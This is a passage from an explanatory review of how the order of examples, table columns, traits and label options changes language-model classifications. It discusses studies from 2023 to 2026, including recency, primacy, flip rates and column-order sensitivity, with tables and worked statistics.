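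A comparison of six patterns is also a weak test. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.45, and only a correlation of almost 0.9 or more would rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Lu and colleagues used a single set of four reviews for this analysis, so the ranking also depends on where each review was placed, not just on the order of the labels. Their finding is evidence against general advice such as "end with a negative example", but not against recency.

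### Later models

In 2026, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on detecting illicit advertisements, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small 2023 model trained to follow instructions. They kept the same examples but grouped them by label. When the illicit examples were nearest the query, the model wrongly flagged many more harmless texts. When the harmless examples were nearest, it wrongly flagged far fewer, at the risk of missing more illicit ones. This is the same recency effect seen in GPT-3.

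Grouping also reduced accuracy noticeably once there were 32 or more examples, in line with what Bertsch and colleagues found in long prompts. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) reports that, in tasks with many classes, most models also became less accurate when examples of the same class were grouped together. Some, including versions of Mistral and InternLM2, could handle only the classes at the end of the prompt.

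Not every model favours the last label overall. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". With twelve examples, Qwen3-4B favoured neither end of the list on average, because some of its internal components promote recent labels and others suppress them. Reordering the examples still changed the odds of the correct label by a factor of more than 2.7 in half of the prompts.

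The widest test of current large models is by Wang and colleagues, who compared four orderings of 25 examples on five-class sentiment classification. The examples were sorted from the most negative class to the most positive, sorted in reverse, left in their original order, or shuffled randomly. The table gives each model's flip rate on 200 test sentences, next to its re-send rate.

| Model | Changed across four orderings (%) | Changed on re-sending (%) |
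|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0 | 6.0 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the order test used three further runs and the re-send test used only one. Noise alone could therefore produce up to three times the re-send rate in the order test. Six models exceed that limit: GPT-5.4, both Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 exceeds it by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 sentences. The limit is probably too high, since the researchers measured the re-send rate at temperature 0.7 and the effect of order at temperature zero,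 where repeated runs usually differ less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed a label on re-sending, so order is almost certainly responsible for most of its 18%.

These figures don't show whether the first or the last examples have more influence, because Wang and colleagues counted changed labels without reporting which labels became more frequent. Their design could show this, since one grouped ordering ends with five "very positive" examples and the other with five "very negative" ones. If the model assigns "very positive" more often under the first ordering than under the second, it has a recency effect. There is good evidence that example order changes the labels that some large models of 2026 assign, but the evidence for primacy or recency specifically comes from older or much smaller models.

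Majority label bias has had even less testing in instruction-tuned models. Liu tested two such models with balanced prompts and with prompts whose examples all had the same label, which was wrong for the query. When the examples were given as plain text, the single-label prompts lowered accuracy by 52 to 87 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points in its normal chat format, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with single-label prompts than with balanced ones in the chat format. Prompt format can therefore change both the size and the direction of the bias, so results from plain-text prompts may not hold in a chat service.

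### What else comes last

When a researcher changes PPNN to NNPP, the reviews move along with their labels. If the model then predicts Positive more often, it may be repeating the last label. But the last review may also be unusually persuasive, whatever its label, or it may resemble the query, so that the model treats it as the closest precedent. A count of Positive predictions over a whole test set doesn't show whether the last example influences all queries equally or mainly those that resemble it.

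An example that matches the query closely enough can apparently override the effect of position. Wu and colleagues placed an exact copy of the query, with its correct label, at a random position among up to 127 unrelated examples. Three of the four models they tested, including Mistral, classified almost every query correctly. However, the models could have classified many of these texts correctly without the copy, and few real prompts contain one.

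*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes majority label bias to the similarity between the examples and the query. In this account, each example adds weight to its label according to how well it matches the query, so a label with more examples gets a larger total.

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) uses points described by coordinates as examples, and compares prompts in which the points nearest to the query come last, come first or are in random order. But neighbouring points tend to share a label, so putting the nearest ones last usually also puts the correct label last. A better score for that ordering could therefore come from the position of the nearest points or the position of the correct label.

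To separate these causes, a researcher could choose four examples for each query: one positive and one negative review that resemble it, and one of each that do not. Across the 24 orderings, each review comes last six times. The results might look like this:

| Last example | Model predicts Positive |
|---|---|
| Positive, similar to the query | 70% |
| Positive, not similar | 60% |
| Negative, not similar | 45% |
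| Negative, similar to the query | 35% |

In this invented case, the last label makes a 15-point difference (60% versus 45%) even when the review does not resemble the query. When the review is similar to the query, the difference is 35 points, more than twice as large. Repeating the test with other reviews of the same label and similarity would show how much the result depends on the particular text. Swapping the two label words throughout the prompt would show whether the model prefers one of them. No published few-shot study appears to combine all these controls.

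Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for one sentence. When they replaced an example's sentence with another of the same class and length, the odds of the correct label changed by only about 8% on average. When the new sentence belonged to the other class but the label stayed the same, making the example wrong, the odds fell by a factor of about 18. The class of a sentence therefore mattered far more than its wording, which makes it less likely that persuasive texts explain the label-pattern results. However, individual sentences could have had opposite effects that canceled out in the average, and the test did not single out the last position.

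### When earlier examples no longer apply

Favouring the last example does not mean ignoring the others. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, measured how long earlier examples keep their influence after the task changes. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict numbers instead of words. Each example was a pair of inputs $x_1, x_2$ with an output $y$, computed by one of two kinds of function:

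$$\text{linear: } y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad \text{quadratic: } y = \frac{w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Every training sequence used a single function with its own random weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The test sequences began with up to 20 linear examples, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic query. The researchers also tested the reverse order, from quadratic to linear.

A few quadratic examples were enough for almost perfect predictions when no linear examples came before them. This is expected because two examples normally determine two unknown weights. Each additional linear example at the start tended to increase the error. More quadratic examples reduced it again, but each one helped less than the one before. However, in the network that recovered best, a small number of linear examples improved predictions when there were very few quadratic ones.

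Recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest from a switch to quadratic examples, but did much worse when the test ended with linear ones. Networks trained on a random mix of both kinds throughout recovered least. These were small networks whose training sequences never contained a switch, and Rød and colleagues caution against applying the numbers to large language models.

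This experiment can't establish whether the persistent influence of early examples is a primacy effect, because the query always belonged to the later function, so the irrelevant examples always came first. They might have done as much harm, or more, directly before the query. Testing this would require keeping the query quadratic and putting the same linear examples after the quadratic ones. The task also differs from few-shot classification, in which all the examples normally follow the same rule.

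### Moving the whole block of examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in a fixed order and moved the whole block to the start or end of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, or to before or after the query in the user's message. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, on eight tasks that included classification, exam questions, arithmetic and summarising. The table gives the accuracy on news classification (AG News) and exam questions (MMLU), averaged over the ten models.

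| Position of the block | AG News | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 80.5% | 69.5% |
| User's message, before the query | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| User's message, after the query | 77.3% | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that examples work best near the start of the prompt, which they call a primacy bias. The averages support a narrower conclusion, that examples should come before the query. The averages for the three positions before the query differ by less than one point on both tasks, and the researchers' significance tests on MMLU found no difference between them. Some small models were more sensitive to position. Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters scored 76% on AG News with the examples at the start of the system prompt and 56% with them after the query, and up to 45.5% of its predictions differed from those it made with the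 usual placement. On a third classification task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, all the models scored between 29% and 36%. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so that task offers no useful evidence about position.

Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 5% on MMLU when the block followed the query. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form, which may explain part of the drop.

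This experiment doesn't test which example has more influence, because the last example in the block stays last wherever the block goes. A model could do best with the block at the top of the prompt and still favour the last label inside it. Because the model processes text from left to right, putting the block after the query also means that it processes the query before any examples, and that the last thing it processes before answering is an example's label.

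Placement can matter for larger models too. Wang and colleagues put the 25 examples before the query, after it, or half on each side. The share of labels that changed across the three placements ranged from 13.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all the examples followed the query.

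## Experiments that reorder the attributes of a case

To test for primacy or recency among attributes, researchers need to know which answer each attribute supports. This is fairly easy for character traits, because "honest" counts in a job applicant's favour and "ruthless" counts against. If the judgement is more favourable when the favourable traits come first, the early traits have more influence. It is much harder for columns of numbers, and most studies of tables measure only whether reordering the columns changes the answers.

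### Asch's lists of traits

In the classic experiment, reported in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read 34 people the words "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" and asked them to describe a person with these traits. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order.

The results showed a primacy effect. Most people in the first group described an able person whose shortcomings did not outweigh their merits, while most in the second described a problem person whose difficulties held back their abilities. The groups also understood the words in the middle of the list differently, as "impulsive" and "critical" tended to sound like good qualities after "intelligent" and like bad ones after "envious".

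Asch thought that the first words set the direction of the impression, and that listeners interpret the later words to fit it. A simpler explanation would be that listeners pay less attention as the list goes on. In another experiment, 52 people heard the first three traits and the last three as descriptions of two different people, and then learned that both described the same person. Of these, 32 found it hard to form a single impression, mostly because the two halves seemed contradictory. Only 9 of 24 people had any difficulty when they heard all six traits as one description from the start. These results fit Asch's explanation.

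The effect did not appear in everyone. Asch read another 24 people the list beginning with "envious", collected their descriptions, and then read them the list in the opposite order. Fourteen said their impression had changed and ten said it had not, some of them because they had waited for the whole list before deciding. A second list, of mostly favourable traits with "evasive" at one end, gave a weaker result in the same direction. One listener who heard "evasive" last said that it "changed my entire idea of the person". A group can therefore show primacy on average even when the last word has the most influence on some of its members.

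### A version for language models

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, turned the experiment into a hiring decision. The two candidates in each of 200 pairs had the same six adjectives, three favourable and three unfavourable, in a different order. One candidate might be "humorous, strong, important, restrained, ungenerous, unreliable", and the other would have the last three adjectives first. Hämäläinen drew the adjectives at random from a list of opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest", that Asch's participants had used to record their impressions.

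The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. In the first test, Hämäläinen showed the model both candidates, marked A and B, and had it choose one to invite to an interview. In the second, Hämäläinen showed it one candidate at a time, had it rate each from 1 to 5, and compared the two ratings.

| Result (% of 200 pairs) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
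|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side: chose the candidate with favourable traits first | 65.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Side by side: chose the candidate with favourable traits last | 31 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Side by side: no preference, or refused | 3.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Rated alone: favourable traits first scored higher | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Rated alone: favourable traits last scored higher | 23 | 59 | 17.5 |
| Rated alone: equal ratings | 67.5 | 39.5 | 77.5 |

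Claude always refused to choose, explaining that the two candidates had the same characteristics in a different order. GPT-4o showed a primacy effect when it chose between candidates. When the models rated each candidate separately, GPT-4o and Claude gave most pairs equal ratings, but when ratings differed, all three models showed a recency effect. The candidate whose favourable traits came last scored higher in 46 pairs and lower in 19 for GPT-4o, higher in 35 and lower in 10 for Claude, and higher in 118 and lower in 3 for Gemini.

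Hämäläinen describes the side-by-side test as closer to Asch's original experiment. But in Asch's main comparison, each group heard only one order, so the separate ratings match it better. In those ratings, the models lean in the opposite direction from people.

### Why choosing and rating can disagree

A forced choice reveals small preferences that a five-point scale hides. GPT-4o chose the candidate whose favourable traits were listed first in 131 pairs, but rated that candidate higher in only 19. At least 112 of those choices were therefore in pairs where it rated the two candidates equally or rated the other one higher. Because the two tests' results come largely from different pairs, the tests can show opposite order effects without contradicting each other on many candidates.

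The two prompts also give the model different information. A model that sees both lists, rather than a single description, can detect that only the order differs, as Claude's replies show. It might then treat the order as a clue to which traits matter most.

Hämäläinen suggests that training to predict the next word gives nearby words more influence. This would explain the recency effect in the ratings, but it cannot explain GPT-4o's choices. The prompt ends with three of candidate B's traits, so a model influenced mainly by the end of the prompt would choose B if those traits were favourable and A if they were unfavourable. In both cases it would choose the candidate whose own list ended with the favourable traits, so it would have shown recency in the choices as well as the ratings.

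A model that judged only by the first three traits in the prompt would also always choose the candidate whose favourable traits come first. The design therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o's preference comes from the traits at the start of the prompt or those at the start of each description.

Hämäläinen's experiment also does not separate the effect of trait order from the effect of the slots A and B. Hämäläinen assigned the slots at random and showed each pair in only one arrangement. A model that always answered "A" would therefore pick the candidate whose favourable traits came first in about half the pairs, the same even split that Gemini produced. The order of the traits may have had no effect on Gemini's choices, or Gemini may have chosen by slot.

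Random assignment to slots partly protects the GPT-4o result. With 200 pairs, the share in which a given slot holds the candidate with favourable traits first has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so a slot preference alone would hardly ever produce 65.5%. But a slot preference could hide a stronger effect of trait order. If the choice depended only on the slot in 60% of pairs and only on trait order in the other 40%, the candidate with favourable traits first would win about 70% of the time (half of the 60%, plus the 40%). Showing each pair twice, with the slots exchanged, would reveal how often the choice depended on the slot.

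Hämäläinen ran both tests on a single day and did not repeat them, so we don't know how much the ratings vary between identical runs. Random variation can turn a tie into an unequal rating, which makes the share of affected pairs uncertain. But it would favour each order about equally often and could hardly produce a lean of 118 to 3. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than the number of pairs it affects. The list of adjectives also classifies "shrewd", "restrained" and "hard-headed" as unfavourable, which many employers would dispute.

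### Column order when a model predicts numbers

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, compared the order of attributes with the order of examples. They used invented data, which the models could not have seen in training. Each case had ten variables, and the outcome was a weighted sum plus a small random error:

$$y = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots + \beta_{10}x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

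The weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_{10}$ lay between 0 and 1 and stayed the same throughout. The prompt gave GPT-4o-mini 10, 20 or 500 solved cases, then a new case whose outcome it had to predict as a number. The task is numeric prediction rather than classification, so there are no labels to flip.

The researchers either shuffled the ten variables, using the same new order in every case, or reversed the order of the solved cases. They then computed the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and the true outcome over 1,000 test cases, and compared it with the error before the change:

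$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{MAE}_{\text{after}}|}{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%.$$

| Values of the variables | Solved cases | Variables shuffled (%) | Solved cases reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 10 | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Bell curve | 20 | 0.1 | 25.9 |
| Bell curve | 500 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| Skewed (exponential) | 10 | 1.4 | 69.2 |
| Skewed (exponential) | 20 | 8.6 | 32.1 |
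| Skewed (exponential) | 500 | 10.5 | 2.0 |

With 10 or 20 solved cases, the order of the cases mattered far more than the order of the variables. At worst, reversing ten cases raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48. Always predicting the average outcome gives an error of 1.59, so the reversal removed most of the examples' benefit. With 500 cases, the order of the variables mattered more.

Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model, does not fit this pattern. On the skewed data with 10 cases, shuffling the variables changed its error by 5.3%, and reversing the cases changed it by 9.7%. With 20 cases, the changes were 9.8% and 3.7%, respectively. Each figure is based on only two orderings, so a different shuffle could change which effect is larger.

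Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order. On the skewed data, this reduced sensitivity to reversed cases from 69% to 44% with 10 cases and from 32% to 15% with 20. With 500 cases, sensitivity rose from 2% to 6%.

For comparison, the error of a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, changed by an average of 0.01% when the variables were reordered. Even the error of TabPFN, a model for tables that its designers tried to make independent of column order, changed by an average of 0.75% to 3%.

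Individual changes can cancel out in total error, just as they can in accuracy. This seems to have happened in the setting with a sensitivity of only 0.1%. Liu and colleagues ran each original prompt a second time and measured how much individual predictions changed. In every setting, including that one, shuffling the variables changed the predictions significantly more than repeating the original prompt did.

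These results don't show whether early or late variables count for more. The researchers found that Llama's attention, an internal weighting of the words in the prompt, was highest for the variables at both ends of a case, but attention is only indirect evidence of influence. Because they chose the true weights themselves, their data would allow a direct test, which is to fit a regression to the model's predictions under each order and estimate the weight it effectively gives each variable. If a variable's estimated weight were 0.5 in the middle of the list and 0.7 at the end, and other variables showed the same pattern, that would be a recency effect.

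### Seven models on real tables

The most detailed evidence on column order in classification comes from Zhang, Ye and Zha's *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026). In October 2026 they tested three ordinary language models and four decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Two of the decision models, Clef and Kev-27B, derive from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the language models. OpenAI built the third, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on GPT-6 Luna, another of the language models. The fourth, Jev, is a closed product from TypeSafe.

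The main task was to classify 3,481 rows from ten datasets without solved examples. The researchers sent each request in its original form and in rewritten forms that kept the information needed for the decision. For example, one row describes a blood donor with the values [21, 3, 750, 70]. Reversing the columns changed this to [70, 750, 3, 21], with the column names and descriptions reordered to match. The researchers checked each rewrite by recovering the original request from it.

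The table gives the share of decisions that differed from the original decisions. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 falls when the model misses cases that belong to the class or wrongly includes cases that don't.

| Model | Re-sent unchanged (%) | Columns shuffled (%) | Columns reversed (%) | Score: original / shuffled / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
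| Jev | 4.7 | 15.9 | 17.5 | 52.1 / 51.6 / 52.8 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 15.0 | 17.6 | 58.4 / 57.8 / 59.4 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 55.2 / 54.8 / 54.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 61.2 / 57.0 / 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 62.5 / 60.3 / 62.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 52.2 / 52.5 / 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 44.0 / 46.3 / 40.7 |

Reordering the columns changed between 15% and 23% of decisions. For every model except GPT-6 Luna, this was at least 10 percentage points above the re-send rate. Writing the row in another format, such as a list or full sentences, had about as large an effect.

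GPT-6 Luna is harder to judge because the researchers ran it at temperature 1, where random sampling raises its re-send rate and hides part of the effect of order. Suppose a new column order lowers the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.4 in a two-way choice. A model that always gives the more probable answer will switch every time. With random sampling, two answers disagree 48% of the time under the old order alone and 52% of the time across the two orders. This large shift adds only 4 points to the flip rate, so GPT-6 Luna's excess of 7 to 10 points could reflect a considerable effect.

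In the other two tasks, reordering the columns also changed the answers of the six models other than GPT-6 Luna. It changed 6% to 13% of their verdicts on whether a table supported a claim, and 6% to 19% of their decisions on whether a record was anomalous. Their re-send rates were below 3% in both tasks. The records for anomaly detection came in batches of 15, and reversing the order of the records within a batch changed 27% of Llama's decisions, more than any change to the columns did.

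Order also affected Clef's classifications in the main task, where the decision models received 16 rows per request, with one question about each. Shuffling the questions changed 15% of Clef's classifications. For the other decision models, shuffling changed hardly more classifications than re-sending the same request did.

### Why the scores move so little

Moving the columns changed the scores of Jev, Clef and Kev-27B by at most 1 point, although about one decision in six flipped. The largest change was 4.2 points, for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Most flips occur in borderline cases, where the old and new answers are about equally likely to be right, so gains and losses largely cancel.

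Zhang and colleagues explain this with the margin, the difference between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the margin is 0.20. At 0.95 and 0.05, it is 2.94. A rewrite that shifts the margin by 0.3 towards the less likely answer will flip the model's answer in the first case but not in the second. For the decision models, a calculation that assumed random shifts of about the same typical size in every case predicted the observed flip rates well.

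At least one of six rewrites changed Jev's answer on 78% of the quarter of rows where it was least confident, but on fewer than 1% of the quarter where it was most confident. Two of the rewrites moved the columns and four changed the format. Jev's confidence was a much poorer guide to whether an answer was right than to whether it would change. On 23% of all rows, Jev's answer was wrong and none of the six rewrites changed it. Its average confidence on those rows was 0.78, against 0.79 on the rows where its answer was stable and right.

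The flips may come from mistakes in matching values to columns, rather than from a model giving some positions too much weight. The original format listed the column descriptions first and then the bare values, so the model had to match them by position, and it may make more mistakes under some orders than others. This explanation is plausible because six of the seven models did worst with this format. Shuffling the columns in a format that puts each name next to its value would test it, but the researchers never changed the order and the format together.

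Separating related columns probably explains few of the flips caused by shuffling, though it could make those columns harder to use together. Reversing the columns keeps neighbours together, and it changed about as many decisions as shuffling did.

Like the study of invented data, this one shows that column order affects classifications, but not whether the first or last columns get more weight. Zhang and colleagues did not determine which class each value supported, so a classification that changed when the columns were reversed could reflect extra weight on either end. To find out which, researchers could train a conventional classifier on each dataset, use it to identify the values that support each class, and then put the values supporting one class first or last, as Asch did with favourable traits.

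### Reversed options and regrouped examples

The same researchers did find a consistent direction when they reordered the label list. Reversing the options changed 22.7% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' classifications, although re-sending the same request never changed any. In each of the three tasks, 92% to 100% of the changes were to the option now listed first, which is a strong primacy effect. The reversal also changed 14% of the classifications to which the model had given a probability of at least 0.8, so the effect was not confined to borderline cases.

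Reversing the options changed 5.9% of classifications for Jev and Kev-27B, about a third as many as changing the column order did. A model can be fairly steady under one kind of reordering and much less steady under another. Clef's result was the same as when the researchers re-sent the request, because its software sorts the options before the model reads them. Qwen changed 13.6% of its classifications and Llama 26.8%. Llama's score also rose from 44.0 to 51.4, a bigger change than any that column order produced.

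GPT-6 Luna changed 13.7% of its answers when the options were reversed and 13.3% when the identical request was repeated. Reversing the options therefore had little visible effect, unlike in the decision model that OpenAI built on GPT-6 Luna. The comparison does not show that GPT-6 Luna is unaffected by the order of its options, because random sampling can hide a shift in the probabilities here too.

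Zhang and colleagues also gave the models 16 solved examples, first grouped by class and then with the classes mixed. Mixing the classes raised the scores of six of the seven models by 0.1 to 3.2 points and lowered Llama's by 0.1. This agrees with the earlier evidence that grouping examples by label tends to reduce accuracy.

Individual decisions changed more than the scores. Mixing the classes, or writing the examples as text instead of arrays, changed 7% to 12% of the decision models' classifications, 7% to 8% of Qwen's and 15% of Llama's. It changed 14% of GPT-6 Luna's, close to the share that changed when the same prompt was sent again. The researchers did not report which classes the models chose more often after the regrouping, so the result does not show whether the first or the last examples had more influence.

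### Studies that found little effect

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, found a smaller effect on accuracy. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on millions of tables, then shuffled the columns in 32 classification tasks. Accuracy fell slightly with 0, 8, 16 or 32 solved examples, and the margins of error overlapped each time.

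They suspect that the original order helped the model, for example by placing a share's highest and lowest price side by side. If so, part of the drop comes from losing useful information, not from position bias. Comparing several random orders with one another, instead of with the original, would exclude this advantage.

Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026), in *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, compared five random column orders and found almost no effect. In their method, a language model with 12 billion parameters converts each row into a list of numbers, and a separate program for tables makes the prediction from these numbers and the original columns. Average accuracy stayed between 80.7% and 81.3% on one collection of classification tasks and between 85.8% and 86.2% on another. The five orders did not differ significantly in overall rank.

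This is good evidence that column order need not affect such a system's overall performance. It is weaker evidence about individual predictions, because Schindler and colleagues reported only average scores. Shuffling Clef's columns moved its score by only 0.6 points but changed 15% of its decisions.

Their system also has an advantage over a language model that answers directly, because its final predictor still has the original columns. The language model reads the training and test rows in the same column order, so the predictor can learn to adapt if a new order shifts all the rows' numbers in a consistent way.

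## Experiments that shuffle the list of possible labels

Primacy and recency are much easier to tell apart in a label list than among attributes, because the positions of the labels the model chooses directly show which position it favours. Most of these experiments use zero-shot prompts. Many use multiple-choice questions, where the labels are four lettered options that change with every question.

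### Two designs

In random shuffling, the researcher puts the labels in a new random order before each prediction and counts how often the model picks the label in each position. A model without position bias picks every position equally often, because each label is equally likely to appear in each one. This holds even if the model makes many mistakes or picks one label more often than the others.

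In forced placement, the researcher puts the correct answer first in every question, then second in every question, and so on, and measures accuracy at each position. The usual summary is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, which is zero if position doesn't matter.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly in any order and picks the first option on the other 30. If the options are shuffled randomly, it picks the first option about 47.5% of the time (17.5 + 30) and each of the others about 17.5%. It scores 100% when the correct answer is always placed first and 70% when the correct answer is always placed elsewhere, a gap of 30 points. If it answered 95 questions correctly in any order, the gap would be only 5 points, even though it would still pick the first option on the other 5. A small gap can therefore mean that the model has little preference for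 a position, or that it answers most questions correctly in any order.

Ok and colleagues proved that the gap splits into two factors, just as the unevenness of the chosen positions does. If the researcher rotates the options so that each one visits every position once, then

$$\text{gap} = \text{flip rate} \times (h_{\max} - h_{\min}),$$

where $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the model's highest and lowest accuracy on the flipping questions alone, as the correct answer moves through the positions. With a flip rate of 20%, and accuracy on those questions between 30% and 80%, the gap is 10 points. Across the open models that Ok and colleagues tested, the gap averaged 16.7 points on questions with at least four options.

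One of their questions was what type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as options A to D. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, correctly answered A. When the researchers moved "heat" to second, third or fourth place, the model still answered A, which was now wrong. In those three orders, it gave "heat" 32% to 44% of the probability and the first option 56% to 68%.

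### ChatGPT and later tests

The best-known early experiment is in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on seven classification datasets. The prompt listed numbered labels, such as "Label 1: change pin". The researchers gave the model each text twice, with the labels in two random orders.

The flip rate ranged from 32.8% to 88.6%. It was highest, at 86% to 89%, on three versions of a task in which the model names the relation between two people or things in a sentence. It was 69.3% for emotions in online comments, 35.7% for requests from bank customers, 34.1% for newsgroup posts and 32.8% for requests to a digital assistant. The length of the label list doesn't explain these differences, since the emotion task had a higher flip rate than the bank task but only 28 labels, compared with 77.

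Wang and colleagues think that label order has more influence when the task is hard. The flip rates show that the model did badly on the relation tasks. If 88% of answers change, at most one of the two answers can be right each time, so accuracy averaged over the two label orders cannot exceed 12% + 44% = 56%.

The model favoured labels near the top of the list in every dataset. However, the researchers describe counting positions only for texts whose label changed, which shows the direction of the effect but exaggerates its size on datasets where most labels stayed the same. They also did not report how often labels changed when the same prompt was sent again, so an unknown part of the flip rate may be noise, even though they used a temperature of zero, but noise would not explain the preference for early labels.

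For comparison, they trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, and its flip rate was 0%. This is little evidence of how well BERT handles lists, because such a classifier has a fixed output for each label and is never given a list.

Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, repeated the shuffling test on 13 models, using five classification tasks with 3,000 test cases each. They recorded a primacy, middle or recency effect when more than 40% of answers fell in the first, middle or last third of the label list, respectively. Chance would rarely move the share in any third more than 2 percentage points from the expected 33%, so the 40% threshold excludes noise but misses weaker effects.

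Primacy appeared in 73 of 104 combinations of model and task. That count doesn't cover label lists alone, because it includes three summarising tasks that measured which of several news articles a summary most resembled. GPT-4 showed no effect on any of the five classification tasks. Three models of the Llama 2 family favoured the middle of the list when classifying emotions, and one of them favoured both ends of a list of 42 relations.

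Other studies have found models that favour the end of the list. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that, with four options, the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested chose the first most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 instead favoured the fourth or last position, and Gemini 1.5 Pro the middle. Primacy is the most common result for models from 2023 and 2024, but testing a model with one list length does not reliably predict which position it will favour with another.

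### Comparing the first place with the middle

Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, tested for primacy and recency separately because a model can favour both ends of a list. A model might, for example, choose the first of four options 35% of the time, the last 35% and the two middle ones 15% each. A single test for unevenness would not distinguish this pattern from a preference for one end. To test for primacy, they discarded all answers in last place and compared the first place with the two middle ones. To test for recency, they discarded all answers in first place instead.

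They used school science questions, with the correct answer in each position in turn, and models with 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters. Some were base models, and others had gone through instruction tuning, further training on examples of instructions and good replies. The effect size is

$$\varphi = \sqrt{3\left[(p_A - \tfrac13)^2 + (p_B - \tfrac13)^2 + (p_C - \tfrac13)^2\right]},$$

where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the shares of the remaining answers that fall on the first three options. It is 0 when the shares are equal and 1.41 when every answer is A. If B and C are equally popular, a $\varphi$ of 1.04 means that A gets 82% of these answers, and a $\varphi$ of 0.04 means that it gets 35%. The table shows the results for the easier questions with four options.

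| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: $\varphi$ | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOR, 1.3 billion | 28% | 1.03 | 28% | 1.10 |
| FLOR, 6.3 billion | 35% | 0.98 | 35% | 1.02 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 28% | 1.15 | 66% | 0.15 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 32% | 1.04 | 80% | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 82% | 0.14 | 88% | 0.04 |

Mina and colleagues conclude that larger models and tuned models have weaker primacy effects. Within each family, size reduced the effect only slightly. Tuning reduced it greatly in BLOOM and slightly in Mistral, but in FLOR $\varphi$ rose a little. The effect is more closely related to accuracy than to size or tuning. The models with a $\varphi$ near 1 answered A to almost everything and scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

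Part of this link is arithmetic, since a model that can answer most questions correctly has few left on which to favour one position. But this does not fully explain why tuned Mistral had a $\varphi$ of only 0.04 at 88% accuracy. A model that could answer 84% of the questions and chose A for the rest would have the same accuracy but a $\varphi$ of about 0.29, so tuned Mistral must have favoured A much less, even on questions it could not answer.

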